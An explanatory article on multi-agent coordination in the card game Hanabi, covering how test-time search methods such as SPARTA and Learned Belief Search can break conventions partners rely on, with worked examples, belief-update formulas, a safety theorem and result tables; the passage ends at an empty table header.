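# How an agent's extra deliberation at test time can break the conventions its partners rely on

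## What are conventions, blueprints and test-time search?

Agents that share a goal but see different parts of the world learn from one another's actions. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver who can't see a pedestrian crossing ahead but can guess that someone is there because other cars have stopped. Such guesses are reliable only if the others act as the observer expects. An agent that works out its move afresh, by simulation or long reasoning, may choose one that looks better by its own calculation but that its partners misread. Much of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

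Suppose Alice and Bob are playing, the red pile is empty and the yellow pile has reached 2. Alice sees a red 1 and a yellow 1 in Bob's hand, and she uses her turn to point out his only red card. Taken literally, the hint tells Bob little about whether he can play the card. Only three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so if he sees no other red card, this one is playable with probability 0.3, and a wrong play loses the team a life. He plays it anyway, because he reasons that Alice would hardly have mentioned a card he could not use. He may also infer that he perhaps holds another 1 that is no longer of use, since a hint about 1s would have been the more obvious choice. Both inferences rely on Alice having chosen this hint over the others she could have given, and not just on what the hint itself reveals. Bard and colleagues give a four-player version of this example.

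### The rules of two-player Hanabi

Each player holds five cards with the faces toward their partner. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team builds one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points.

On each turn a player hints, discards or plays. To hint, the player names a colour or a rank, points to every matching card in the partner's hand, and uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. A play succeeds if the card comes next on its pile; otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a pile also recovers a token. The game ends when the team completes all five piles, when it loses its third life, or when each player has taken one last turn after the deck runs out.

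Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero. Many studies depart from this rule, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. For example, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) lets such a team keep the points it had.

Bard and colleagues calculate that two players can give at most 29 hints in a game and have 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a rank. One hint can cover several cards, but there are still too few hints to identify every card in full. A team that wants a high score therefore has to communicate more with a hint than its literal content.

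### Conventions

A convention is a shared pattern of acting and interpreting that works because each partner expects the others to follow it. The definition goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* treats conventions as regularities of behaviour that solve a coordination problem within a group. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view. Conventions are also somewhat arbitrary, because the group could have settled on different ones.

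Some conventions are much more arbitrary than others. "Point at playable cards, and play what your partner points at" is close to common sense, and beginners often discover it in their first game. The rule "hinting red means play the second card", an example from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), is highly arbitrary because it ignores what the hint reveals about the cards. Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves often develop arbitrary rules like this.

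Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, measured how much players rely on conventions, using a method from an earlier study that Fukushima co-wrote. For every card played, they computed the exact probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then compared it with how often plays failed. In 425 human games from an online platform, plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than the literal reading implies. For an agent trained to read past actions only literally, the difference was 1.6 percentage points. The human figure may not generalize, because the platform's players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions. Conventions may also not explain the whole gap, since a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards would produce one too. The gap also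 doesn't measure skill, since the most convention-reliant agent in the comparison had a smaller gap than the humans but averaged 24.16 points to their 18.52.

Conventions also depend on one another. If Alice always points at a playable card when Bob has one, then Bob can infer from a turn on which she points at nothing that he has none. Fukushima and Puphal saw a related effect when they stopped trained agents from making the plays that relied most on convention. When they blocked such plays in one kind of situation at a time, the separate losses added up to 0.77 points. Blocking them in all those situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, because the agents could no longer shift the lost meaning to other situations. An agent that changes how it uses one signal may therefore disrupt how its partners read several others.

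### Blueprints, beliefs and common knowledge

Researchers model games like Hanabi as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. In a Dec-POMDP, several agents act in the same environment, none of them sees the environment's whole state, and all receive the same reward.

- The history τᵢ is everything agent *i* has observed and done so far.
- The policy πᵢ assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history that agent *i* might have. The joint policy π is the collection of all the agents' policies.
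- The value Q_π(τᵢ, *a*) is the total reward that agent *i* can expect from now on if it takes action *a* and everyone follows π afterwards. In Hanabi that means points still to come.

A blueprint is a joint policy that all partners agree on before play. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for the policy from which its search method starts. A blueprint can be a set of hand-written rules, as in the Hanabi program SmartBot, or a trained neural network. The blueprint covers every situation that could arise, and a convention is a pattern within it, such as Alice's habit of pointing at playable cards.

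The blueprint lets Bob calculate what his red card is likely to be instead of guessing. His belief is a probability distribution over the hands he might be holding. When Alice gives the red hint, he checks what the blueprint would have had her do on seeing each of those hands, and rules out every hand for which she would have done something else. If the blueprint reserves that hint for playable cards, he rules out all hands with a red 2, 3, 4 or 5 in that position, and the probability of a red 1 rises from 0.3 to 1.

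The same calculation goes wrong if Alice did not follow the blueprint, because Bob then rules out his actual hand. Sometimes he rules out every possible hand. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) warns that this can happen with exact beliefs even when the partner departs only slightly from the blueprint. When Bard and colleagues tried to pair SmartBot with a trained agent, SmartBot crashed in every game because its partner made moves that its rules treat as impossible.

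Bob's inference also requires common knowledge that Alice follows the blueprint, meaning that he knows it, she knows that he knows it, and so on without end. Lewis's book also contains the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. In Hanabi, the piles, the discards, the past hints and the blueprint are common knowledge, but the identity of Bob's red card is not, since only Alice can see it.

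None of this is available without a prior agreement. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve Hanabi agents by the same method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play, where an agent plays with the partner it was trained with, but 2.52 in cross-play, where separately trained agents meet. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as "play your second card". A high self-play score is therefore poor evidence that an agent can coordinate with a new partner at the first meeting with no agreed policy, which is called zero-shot coordination.

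### Why agents search, and three ways of doing it

Although a blueprint makes actions readable, an agent may leave it because a blueprint has to prescribe an action for every situation in the game, and no stored policy gets all of them right. Facebook AI (2019) explained, when it presented its Hanabi search program, that even the best trained strategies only roughly approximate the best move in a given position and sometimes choose plainly bad ones. Test-time search is computation during play that goes beyond running the stored policy and focuses on the current position. The gain in Hanabi is large, with SmartBot averaging 22.99 points by its rules alone and 24.21 when one of the two players searches.

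The simplest method uses rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game. In SPARTA, the search method of Lerer and colleagues, Alice draws a possible hand for herself from her belief. For each of her roughly 20 legal actions, she then simulates the rest of the game, with both players following the blueprint after that action. Her estimate of Q for each action is its average final score over many draws. She deviates from the blueprint only if another action's estimate exceeds the blueprint action's by more than a set margin, which was 0.05 points in the experiments.

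The simulated Bob reads hints as the blueprint prescribes, so if a deviation would lead him to play the wrong card, Alice's estimate for that deviation already includes the lost life. Lerer and colleagues could therefore prove that search by one player does not lower the team's expected score, apart from sampling error, as long as the real Bob behaves like the simulated one.

A second method changes the policy itself during play. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, start from the blueprint's neural network and train it further on simulated games that begin in the current position. In their main single-player setting, the network takes 5,000 training steps to improve the next three moves. The agent then compares the new policy with the blueprint on 10,000 simulated games and uses the new policy for those three moves if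 it scores at least 0.05 points higher. The blueprint alone averaged 24.23. Fine-tuning by one player raised this to 24.59, while SPARTA reached 24.57 from the same blueprint, and the difference between the two methods is too small to mean much. SPARTA took about 4 seconds per move and fine-tuning took 88. The argument for fine-tuning is that it can look several moves ahead and let both players change their policies together, which rollouts over single actions cannot do.

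Language models deliberate in a third way, by writing out a chain of reasoning before they act. In one of their Hanabi prompts, for example, Ramesh and colleagues instruct the model to work out probabilities for each card before it chooses a move. This resembles belief tracking followed by search, but two parts are usually missing.

One missing part is the blueprint. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model that picks its moves one at a time acts on an implicit policy for its own role and never produces a joint policy. Its experiments also include models that write a joint policy as a program, which comes closer to having a blueprint. The other missing part is an exact model of the partner. SPARTA can look up what Bob would do with any hand and after any hint, whereas a language model has to predict this from general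 knowledge and the game so far, and its prediction may be wrong with no sign of the error in its reasoning. The safeguards of the other two methods are then hard to apply, because there is no stored action to return to and no measured gain to compare with a margin.

### Broken and imagined conventions

Extra deliberation can go wrong in two ways that look alike to an observer, because in both the partner misreads the agent's action.

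A convention is broken when one partner departs from a rule that both really share. Suppose Alice thinks for a long time and points at a red 4 to save it from being discarded, but doesn't consider how Bob will read the hint. He follows the rule they both know, plays the card and loses a life. The same can happen to two careful searchers if each assumes the other is still following the blueprint. When Lerer and colleagues let both players search on top of SmartBot in this way, and deviate from it however small the estimated gain, the average score fell from 22.99 to 14.41 at best.

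An agent can imagine a convention that doesn't exist. Hu, Lerer and colleagues describe a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and receive 1 point if they choose the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the expected reward is 0.1. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, both players should choose it, because it is the only one that the rules single out. An agent that persuades itself that one of the other nine is the obvious choice has an expected reward of about 0.11. Language models can reason themselves into the same position. In a signalling game that Hayler and colleagues ran, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave a light opposite meanings, and each model presented its own as the usual one.

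The two failures call for different remedies. Alice can repair a broken convention by returning to the blueprint or by making sure Bob knows how she now chooses her hints. The blueprint doesn't help with an imagined convention, because the partners never agreed on a blueprint, so it is better to choose an action that doesn't depend on a shared interpretation. The pair's performance without the extra deliberation can help identify which failure has occurred. SmartBot's players scored 22.99 points without it, so they had a working convention to break, while the strangers at the levers had none.

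## How can two individual improvements make a team worse?

A search method that raises SmartBot's score when one player uses it can ruin the score when both do. The method assumes that the searcher's partner follows the blueprint, which is no longer true for either player when both search.

Two individual improvements can make a team worse even when no information is hidden. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) describe a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team receives 0 if both choose 0, 2 if exactly one chooses 1, and −1 if both choose 1. If both currently choose 0, each can work out that switching to 1 would raise the reward from 0 to 2 if the other kept choosing 0. Both switch, and the team gets −1, the worst result in the game. The same thing happens if the agents choose at random, as long as each picks 0 with a probability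 *p* above 0.6. Against such a partner, choosing 1 earns 3*p* − 1 on average and choosing 0 earns 2 − 2*p*, so 1 looks better to both.

Zhong and colleagues study agents in training, and their remedy is to update them one after another, so that the second adapts to the first one's new policy. Hanabi players already take turns, but this doesn't protect them, because Bob sees Alice's move but not the policy that led her to it. Without the policy, he can't tell what the move implies about his own cards.

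### How a deviation corrupts a partner's belief

Bob learns about his hand from Alice's action by Bayes' rule. In the notation of Lerer and colleagues, slightly simplified, his probability for a hand *h* after Alice takes action *a* is

B_new(*h*) = B(*h*) · π(*a* | *h*) / Σ B(*h′*) · π(*a* | *h′*)

Here B(*h*) is the probability Bob gave hand *h* before Alice moved, and π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that Alice would take action *a* if she saw him holding it. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hands he considers possible and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The full formula has one more factor for whatever else Bob observes, such as the literal content of a hint or the face of a card he has just played.

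SPARTA assumes a blueprint that prescribes exactly one action in each situation, so π(*a* | *h*) is either 1 or 0, and the update deletes the hands that don't fit her action.

Bob uses the blueprint as π when he updates his belief, but if Alice searched, he should use the policy her search produces. Whenever she deviates from the blueprint, he assigns zero probability to his true hand. Later updates can't raise that probability, because each one multiplies the previous value.

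Bob may eventually rule out every hand he could be holding. Suppose Alice pointed at a red 4 to save it, and Bob is now certain that it is a red 1. He plays it and sees a 4. Every hand he still thought possible had a red 1 in that place, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives him no belief. This can also happen immediately if Alice makes a move that the blueprint would not make for any hand Bob could hold. A search program in Bob's position then cannot start, because it has no hands to draw for its rollouts.

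Bob's beliefs are also distorted on turns when Alice does exactly what the blueprint prescribes. What a hint implies depends on all the situations in which she would give it, including those that didn't occur. If she would sometimes hint at a useless card, a hint at a playable card is weaker evidence than Bob thinks. He is right about the card this time, but too confident, and he may take a risk he would otherwise have declined.

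A misread hint can do more damage when partners rely more heavily on that kind of hint. Fukushima and Puphal grouped the plays in their human games by what had happened just before each one. Right after a colour hint touched the card, plays failed about 41 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information, compared with about 20 points after a rank hint. The gap was largest, at about 61 points, for the rare plays in which a colour hint touched one card and the partner responded by playing a different one. In those cases, the hint's literal content provides very little information about the card played, so if a player gives the hint for some private reason, the partner has almost no other information to rely on.

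### A worked example

The following game is an illustration with invented payoffs. Bob holds a card that is equally likely to be playable or dead (no longer usable by the team). Only Alice can see which it is, and she either gives a hint or stays silent.

Under the blueprint, Alice hints if the card is playable. Bob plays the card after a hint, which earns 1 point if it is playable and costs 1 if it is dead. If she stays silent, he discards it for 0 points. Two features of the game give the players a reason to leave the blueprint:

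- In half of the dead cases, a hint also brings a side benefit of 1.5 points, perhaps because it tells Bob something useful about another card. Alice can see when this is so.
- Bob can gamble on the card instead of simply playing it. The gamble earns 2 points if the card is playable and costs 6 if it is dead.

If both follow the blueprint, the team earns 1 point in half of the games and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.5.

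Now only Alice searches. When the card is dead and a hint would bring the side benefit, silence is worth 0. A hint gains 1.5 points, but she knows Bob will misread it and play the dead card, which loses 1. The net gain is 0.5, so she hints. When there is no side benefit, a hint would only lose a point, so she stays silent. The team's average rises to 0.625.

If only Bob searches, he concludes from a hint that the card is certainly playable, and he is right because Alice is following the blueprint. The gamble is worth 2 and the ordinary play 1, so he gambles. The average is 1.0.

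When both search, each assuming that the other follows the blueprint, Alice hints at some dead cards and Bob gambles on every hint.

| Who searches | Playable card (1/2 of games) | Dead card, no side benefit (1/4) | Dead card, side benefit (1/4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only Alice | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Only Bob | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | −4.5 | −0.125 |

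The formula shows where Bob goes wrong. Under the blueprint, Alice hints with probability 1 if the card is playable and 0 if it is dead, so he calculates

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

In fact she now hints at half of the dead cards, and the correct calculation is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

The gamble is better than the ordinary play only if the card is playable with probability above 5/6. At 2/3, the gamble is worth −2/3 of a point and the ordinary play is worth 1/3, so Bob loses a point by gambling, although he calculates that he gains one.

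Alice also makes a mistake about what Bob will do next. She expects his response to her hint at a dead card to lose 1 point, but it loses 6. If their separate gains of 0.125 and 0.5 had added up, the team would have averaged 1.125 points. It averages 1.25 less than that because Bob loses 5 extra points on a dead card in a quarter of the games.

If Bob knew Alice's actual policy, he would avoid this failure by playing the card instead of gambling, and the average would be 0.625. That is above the blueprint's average but well below the 1.0 achieved when only Bob searches, because Alice's extra hints have made the signal less reliable.

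Whether independent search by both players helps or hurts the team depends on how much the team loses when a player acts on a false belief. If a failed gamble lost only 1 point, the same as a failed play, Bob's overconfidence would do no harm, and the team would average 1.125 with both players searching. In Hanabi the loss can be severe, since a wrong play loses both a card and a life.

### Two independent searchers in Hanabi

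In the appendix to their paper, Lerer and colleagues report tests of independent search with SmartBot as the blueprint. The plain method broke down because players reached situations in which their beliefs ruled out every possible hand. The researchers therefore made each player slightly unsure about the partner's strategy and varied how unsure. They also varied the deviation threshold, the margin that determines whether a player deviates from the blueprint or falls back on it.

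| Deviation threshold (points) | Belief uncertainty 0.05 | Belief uncertainty 0.1 | Belief uncertainty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.41 | 14.22 | 13.69 |
| 0.1 | 23.62 | 23.48 | 22.41 |
| 0.2 | 24.18 | 24.12 | 23.57 |
| 0.5 | 24.02 | 24.01 | 23.83 |

With no threshold, the team does far worse than the 22.99 that the SmartBot blueprint scores without search. Part of the drop probably comes from games that score zero because the team loses its third life, though we can't confirm this from the averages alone. A threshold of only 0.1 points recovers most of the loss, and at 0.2 the team scores more than a point above the blueprint. No setting beats the 24.21 that the team scores when only one player searches.

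The best setting scores only 0.03 points below a single searcher, and the scores for independent search come without error margins, so the difference could be chance. The safer reading is that a second independent searcher added nothing even at the best settings and greatly lowered the score at the worst.

#### What belief uncertainty does

Lerer and colleagues describe this parameter only as uncertainty about the partner's strategy. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work through a common form of it, in which the partner during training picks one of the |U| available actions at random with probability ε and otherwise follows the known policy. The probability π(*a* | *h*) is then 1 − ε + ε/|U| for a hand that would have led the policy to this action, and ε/|U| for any other hand. Since this probability is never 0, an unexpected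 action can no longer remove every hand from the belief.

Noise of this kind makes Bob only slightly more suspicious. The red card in the earlier example is playable with probability 0.3 before he considers why Alice gave the hint. With 20 available actions and ε at 0.05, a hint that the blueprint reserves for playable cards raises that probability to about 0.994, compared with 1 under the exact update. Bob will still play the card, but if it turns out to be a 4, his belief can now recover because hands with a red 4 still have a little probability. In the worked example, where Alice has only two actions, ε would have to exceed 1/3 before Bob stopped gambling.

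In the experiment, more uncertainty about Alice's actions lowered the score at every threshold, even though Alice really does deviate from the blueprint. This is probably because random noise is a poor model of a partner who searches. Alice deviates in particular situations, where her rollouts show a gain, but uniform noise makes Bob discount all her signals, including the many that follow the blueprint. Hu and Foerster call this effect a blurring of the belief. When ε is 1, Bob learns nothing from her choice of action.

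### Why a threshold repairs most of the damage

Lerer and colleagues justify the threshold by pointing out that players who deviate "are corrupting their partner's beliefs", so they should do it only for a substantial benefit. In effect, the threshold roughly compensates for a loss that the rollouts leave out. Alice's estimate includes what a misled blueprint player would lose, but not what Bob will lose by searching from a false belief.

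Even a small threshold for leaving the blueprint helps a lot, because many deviations barely improve the expected score. Several of a player's legal actions may be nearly equally good, and the estimates of their value are noisy. SPARTA runs at least 100 rollouts per action before it drops the unpromising ones. If final scores differ by about 2 points from one rollout to the next, an average over 100 rollouts is typically off by 0.2, and an average over 10,000 by 0.02. Without a threshold, a player leaves the blueprint whenever another action has a higher estimate, even if only by luck. A lone searcher loses little by switching between actions that are about equally good. When both players search, each switch also makes the partner rule out the true hand, or nearly so once there is some uncertainty.

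The benefit then reinforces itself, because when Alice deviates less, Bob's beliefs are more accurate and the gains he estimates are more often real. The same holds for her when he deviates less. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* that plain rollout search can do badly in games with a shared reward because the beliefs that fit the searching policy drift too far from those that fit the blueprint. A threshold limits this drift by making deviations rare.

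Departures from the blueprint are also rare in ordinary use. Sokota and colleagues note that SPARTA and the fine-tuning method of Fickinger and colleagues make them on only a handful of turns per game, because the alternative usually fails to beat the blueprint's move by the required margin. Fickinger and colleagues kept a margin of 0.035 points even in a version where both players receive the same new policy and neither misreads the other. Lerer and colleagues found that, with a single searcher, a margin of 0.05 raised the average score even with many rollouts, when sampling error should matter little. They suggest that SmartBot's own moves may leave more for later searches to improve.

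Two searchers using a demanding threshold of 0.5 points still averaged 24.02, about a point more than SmartBot without search. Much of the value of search therefore seems to come from a few decisions where the blueprint is badly wrong. A team can most easily do without the smaller corrections, which presumably cause most of the corrupted beliefs at a threshold of zero.

### Why two independent searchers don't beat one

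Whether the threshold allows a deviation depends on how much the deviating player expects to gain, but the harm depends on how the partner acts on a false belief, and the two need not go together. A threshold can work in the worked example because Alice's estimated gain from hinting at a dead card is 0.5 points and Bob's from gambling is 1. A threshold of 0.6 stops only Alice, and the team averages 1.0. A threshold of 1.2 stops both and returns the team to the blueprint's average of 0.5. But if the side benefit were 2.2 points instead of 1.5, Alice's estimated gain would be 1.2, more than Bob's, and any threshold below 1 would let both deviate. The team would then average 0.05, far below the blueprint.

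The estimates that players compare with the threshold are also unreliable once a partner has deviated. Bob's estimated gain of 1 point was really a loss of 1, and he could not have noticed the error because his calculation was correct given his belief. More rollouts would not have helped, because they would have made his estimate more precise without correcting that belief.

A second experiment found the same ordering with a different blueprint and a different way of tracking beliefs. In *Learned Belief Search*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) replaced SPARTA's exact beliefs with a neural network that predicts a player's own hand card by card. They trained the network on games in which everyone followed the blueprint, and warned that its predictions would become inaccurate if more than one player searched. The blueprint alone averaged 24.08. One searcher raised the average to 24.48, but two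 independent searchers reached only 24.34, so adding the second searcher erased about a third of the first one's gain. The difference is several times the standard error.

Several features may explain why the loss is much smaller than SmartBot's collapse. The players had a deviation threshold of 0.05 points. Their blueprint was stronger, which left fewer large gains available. A player also returned to the blueprint if the belief network could not produce enough hands consistent with the visible cards. Hu and colleagues did not test these features separately for two searchers, so it is unclear which mattered most.

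Single-agent search can be seen as independent search in which one player's threshold is so high that she never deviates. Her partner then always interprets her moves and predicts her responses correctly, apart from sampling error. Lerer and colleagues proved that search does not lower the expected score under this condition. Lowering her threshold lets her correct her own mistakes, but each correction makes her partner's search less accurate. In both Hanabi experiments, this harm was at least as large as the benefit. But teams score higher with two searchers than with one when each player reconstructs the other's search before interpreting its result.

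## When is one agent's search guaranteed not to hurt the team?

Lerer and colleagues proved their guarantee for single-agent SPARTA, the simpler of their two search methods, in which one player searches and everyone else follows the blueprint. If Bob always follows the blueprint, Alice can calculate his behaviour and treat him as part of the environment, like the shuffled deck. She is then the only one making decisions, and since the players share one score, whatever raises her expected reward raises the team's.

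### How single-agent SPARTA works

Alice keeps a list of every hand she could be holding, with a probability for each. There are 25 kinds of card and five positions, so the list has at most 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, entries. The search has three steps:

1. When new cards become visible, Alice recalculates the probabilities from the cards that remain. When Bob gives her a hint, she deletes the hands that don't match it.
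2. After each of Bob's moves, she deletes the hands for which the blueprint would have had him do something else.
3. On her own turn, she runs the rollouts described earlier, trying every legal action on each hand she draws, and chooses the action with the highest average score, subject to the deviation threshold.

Alice tests all her actions on the same hands, so an unusually good or bad hand affects every average alike and distorts the comparison less. Lerer and colleagues also stop simulating an action once its average falls well below the best one. Together with the deviation threshold, this reduced the number of rollouts tenfold. A game with SmartBot as the blueprint still took about 150,000 rollouts and two hours on one processor core.

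The simulated Alice never searches again, but the real one will search on every later turn, so her estimates tend to be too low. In the experiments, the estimated score of the best move began at the blueprint's average and rose steadily as the game went on. SPARTA could look further ahead, but the computation required grows quickly. Fickinger and colleagues put Hanabi's branching factor at around 500, partly because players keep drawing new cards, and consider a search of even three moves impractical with this method.

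The basic idea predates Hanabi research. Hu and colleagues cite the rollout algorithm of Bertsekas and Castañon (1999), which improves a given policy in much the same way for a single decision-maker. SPARTA applies the same idea to a team, where Alice has to infer her hidden hand partly from her partner's moves.

### The theorem and its proof

Lerer and colleagues proved that

V(search) − V(blueprint) ≥ −2TΔ|A| / √N

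- V(search) and V(blueprint) are the team's expected scores with and without search.
- T is the largest number of moves a game can have.
- Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total reward.
- |A| is the number of actions.
- N is the number of rollouts before each move, divided equally among the actions.

The proof starts with a single move. Suppose the blueprint prescribes action *b*, but Alice chooses *a* because it has the highest rollout average. Write Q for an action's true expected score and Q̂ for its rollout average. What she loses by choosing *a* is

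Q(*b*) − Q(*a*) = [Q(*b*) − Q̂(*b*)] + [Q̂(*b*) − Q̂(*a*)] + [Q̂(*a*) − Q(*a*)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because *a* has the highest average. The other two are sampling errors, so Alice loses at most twice the largest sampling error among her actions. Each average comes from N/|A| rollouts with results in a range of width Δ, and standard results on such averages limit how large the errors can be. The expected loss from one move is at most

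Δ √(2|A| ln(2|A|) / N)

Lerer and colleagues round this up to 2Δ|A|/√N, which is simpler.

The result extends to the whole game by induction. Suppose one team searches for the first *t* moves and then follows the blueprint, while a second team searches for the first *t* + 1 moves before doing so. Their policies differ only at move *t* + 1, and the rollouts at that move simulate the blueprint play that follows it. The second team can therefore do worse by at most the loss from one searched move. Starting from the blueprint and adding one searched move at a time gives a total loss of at most T times that amount.

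For Hanabi, reasonable values are T = 60, Δ = 25, |A| = 20 and N = 10,000. The permitted loss is then

2 × 60 × 25 × 20 / √10,000 = 600 points

in a game with a maximum score of 25. The version before rounding gives about 3 points per move, or 182 over the game. Counting only the 30 moves that Alice makes herself halves this to 91, which still rules nothing out. Alice would need 5.76 million rollouts per move to bring the published bound down to 25 points, and 360 billion to bring it down to 0.1.

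The bound is so loose because it has to cover the worst case at every move. It allows for final scores anywhere from 0 to 25, whereas most games between competent players end within a few points of each other. Alice is also most likely to pick the wrong action when two actions are almost equally good, and then the mistake barely lowers the expected score. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing that the permitted loss shrinks to zero as the number of rollouts grows, whatever the blueprint. For practical numbers of rollouts, the evidence that search is safe comes from measured scores.

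### Assumptions behind the guarantee

Alice's partners have to follow the blueprint exactly. She uses it to interpret Bob's past moves and predict his next ones, so if he departs from it even once, she may rule out the hand she actually holds. The blueprint also has to specify how Bob responds to moves it would never have Alice make, because her search may choose them. Bob's own beliefs don't have to be correct, because the rollouts already include any harm from misleading him.

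Alice also has to know which policy Bob follows. Even if Bob is perfectly consistent, her search can hurt the team if she has the wrong model of him. In the earlier worked example, suppose Bob always gambles after a hint, but Alice thinks he simply plays the card. The team averages 1.0 if she follows the blueprint. If she searches, she hints at some dead cards, expecting to gain half a point each time, but loses 4.5 points instead, and the average falls to −0.125. Lerer and colleagues consider exact knowledge a fair assumption when one organisation builds all the agents, such as a company's self-driving cars or a team of factory robots. They leave search with an imperfect model of the partner to future work.

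Only one player may search, because a partner who searches independently is no longer following the blueprint.

Finally, the proof assumes that Alice draws hands with their true probabilities, so her beliefs have to be exact. If 2% of the probability in her belief is on the wrong hands, her estimate for an action can be off by up to 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 points, and she can lose up to twice that, a full point, on a single move. Increasing N does not reduce this error.

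### Does the guarantee protect the convention?

The theorem limits the loss in average score, and a team can raise its average by breaking a convention. In the worked example, Alice's search raises the average, but a hint that always meant a playable card now means one only two times out of three.

This is fine as long as Bob keeps trusting the hints. A person in his place would probably notice that they had become less reliable and start to discount them. If Bob did the same, he would no longer be following the blueprint, and Alice's calculations would be wrong even though she had met every condition of the theorem when she began.

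An agent that should stay close to a convention therefore needs a further constraint. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested one in Hanabi by training a blueprint to imitate human players and penalizing search for moving away from that blueprint. The agent predicted human moves at least as well as the blueprint did and scored much higher in self-play.

A result from Stratego, a two-player war game with hidden pieces, suggests how badly unconstrained search can do against players who don't match its model. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) rated versions of their program on the Elo scale used in chess. The neural network alone rated 2095. Adding search with a penalty for leaving the network's policy raised the rating to 2218, but adding search without the penalty lowered it to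 1733. The researchers attribute the drop to search exploiting quirks of the network that other opponents didn't share. We can't infer much about teams from the size of the drop, because Stratego players are opponents, but a searcher with a wrong model of its partner faces the same problem.

### How much one searcher gains in Hanabi

Lerer and colleagues added a single searcher to several blueprints, including the neural networks SAD and DQN. Hu and Foerster trained SAD with their Simplified Action Decoder, and Lerer and colleagues trained DQN with a more standard method.

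| Blueprint | Players | Average without search | Average with one searcher | Perfect games without search | Perfect games with one searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 2 | 22.99 | 24.21 | 29.6% | 59.1% |
| DQN | 2 | 23.45 | 24.30 | 46.8% | 63.5% |
| SAD | 2 | 24.08 | 24.53 | 56.1% | 71.1% |
| SAD | 3 | 23.99 | 24.61 | 50.4% | 74.5% |
| SAD | 4 | 23.81 | 24.49 | 41.5% | 64.2% |
| SAD | 5 | 23.01 | 23.91 | 13.9% | 32.9% |
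| Hat-coding | 2 | 19.45 | 22.78 | 0.28% | 10.0% |
| Hat-coding | 3 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 49.1% | 85.9% |
| Hat-coding | 4 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| Hat-coding | 5 | 24.89 | 24.94 | 91.5% | 95.5% |

Search raised the average score in every case, by far more than the standard errors. It closed between 45% and 79% of the gap to 25 points, and the true share is higher because some shuffles make a perfect score impossible. In five-player games, SAD gained 0.90 points even though only one player was searching. Experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that the best humans might reach a perfect score in 60% to 70% of two-player games, but there are no reliable statistics.

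The hat-coding bot, named after puzzles in which people work out the colour of their own hats, follows one of the most arbitrary conventions in Hanabi. Each hint stands for a number, which is the sum of separate instructions to all the other players, wrapped around like the hours on a clock. Each player sees everyone else's cards, so they can work out the other players' instructions and subtract them to find their own. One hint can instruct four partners at once, but the bot loses this advantage in two-player games and does poorly.

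Search gave the two-player hat-coding team the largest gain in the table, 3.33 points. The literal content of a hint is irrelevant under this convention, but Alice can still search because she only has to calculate how Bob will respond, whether or not a human would find his response natural.

Lerer and colleagues also used search to improve the blueprint. They recorded 1.3 million games in which one player searched on top of SmartBot, then trained a network called CloneBot to imitate that player. CloneBot averaged 23.32 without search, up from SmartBot's 22.99, and 24.37 when one player searched on top of it. Both players can benefit from the earlier searches without misreading each other because the improved policy is now their agreed policy. However, CloneBot kept only about a quarter of the gain from searching on top of SmartBot, and repeating the process is not guaranteed to produce the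 best joint policy.

### Learned Belief Search

Exact beliefs take a lot of computation, because Alice has to check every possible hand after each of Bob's moves. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the size of the hand. When Hu and colleagues gave each player six cards instead of five, SPARTA took eight times as long per game. With seven cards, it ran out of memory on a machine with 64 gigabytes.

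Their alternative, Learned Belief Search, changes three parts of the method:

- The belief network replaces the list of hands. It predicts Alice's cards from oldest to newest, each one given those before it, and she throws away any complete hand that contradicts the cards she can see.
- Rollouts stop after a fixed number of moves. The blueprint network then estimates how many points are still to come, so the agent doesn't have to simulate the rest of the game.
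- The blueprint network stores public information separately from private information. Alice can then try out a new hand without replaying the whole game to find out what her partner's network would remember.

With rollouts of 16 moves, the method kept most of the gain while using much less computation. In the seven-card game, Hu and colleagues reduced the hint tokens to four because the blueprint would otherwise have been almost perfect.

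| Cards per hand | Blueprint | SPARTA | Learned Belief Search |
|---|---|---|---|
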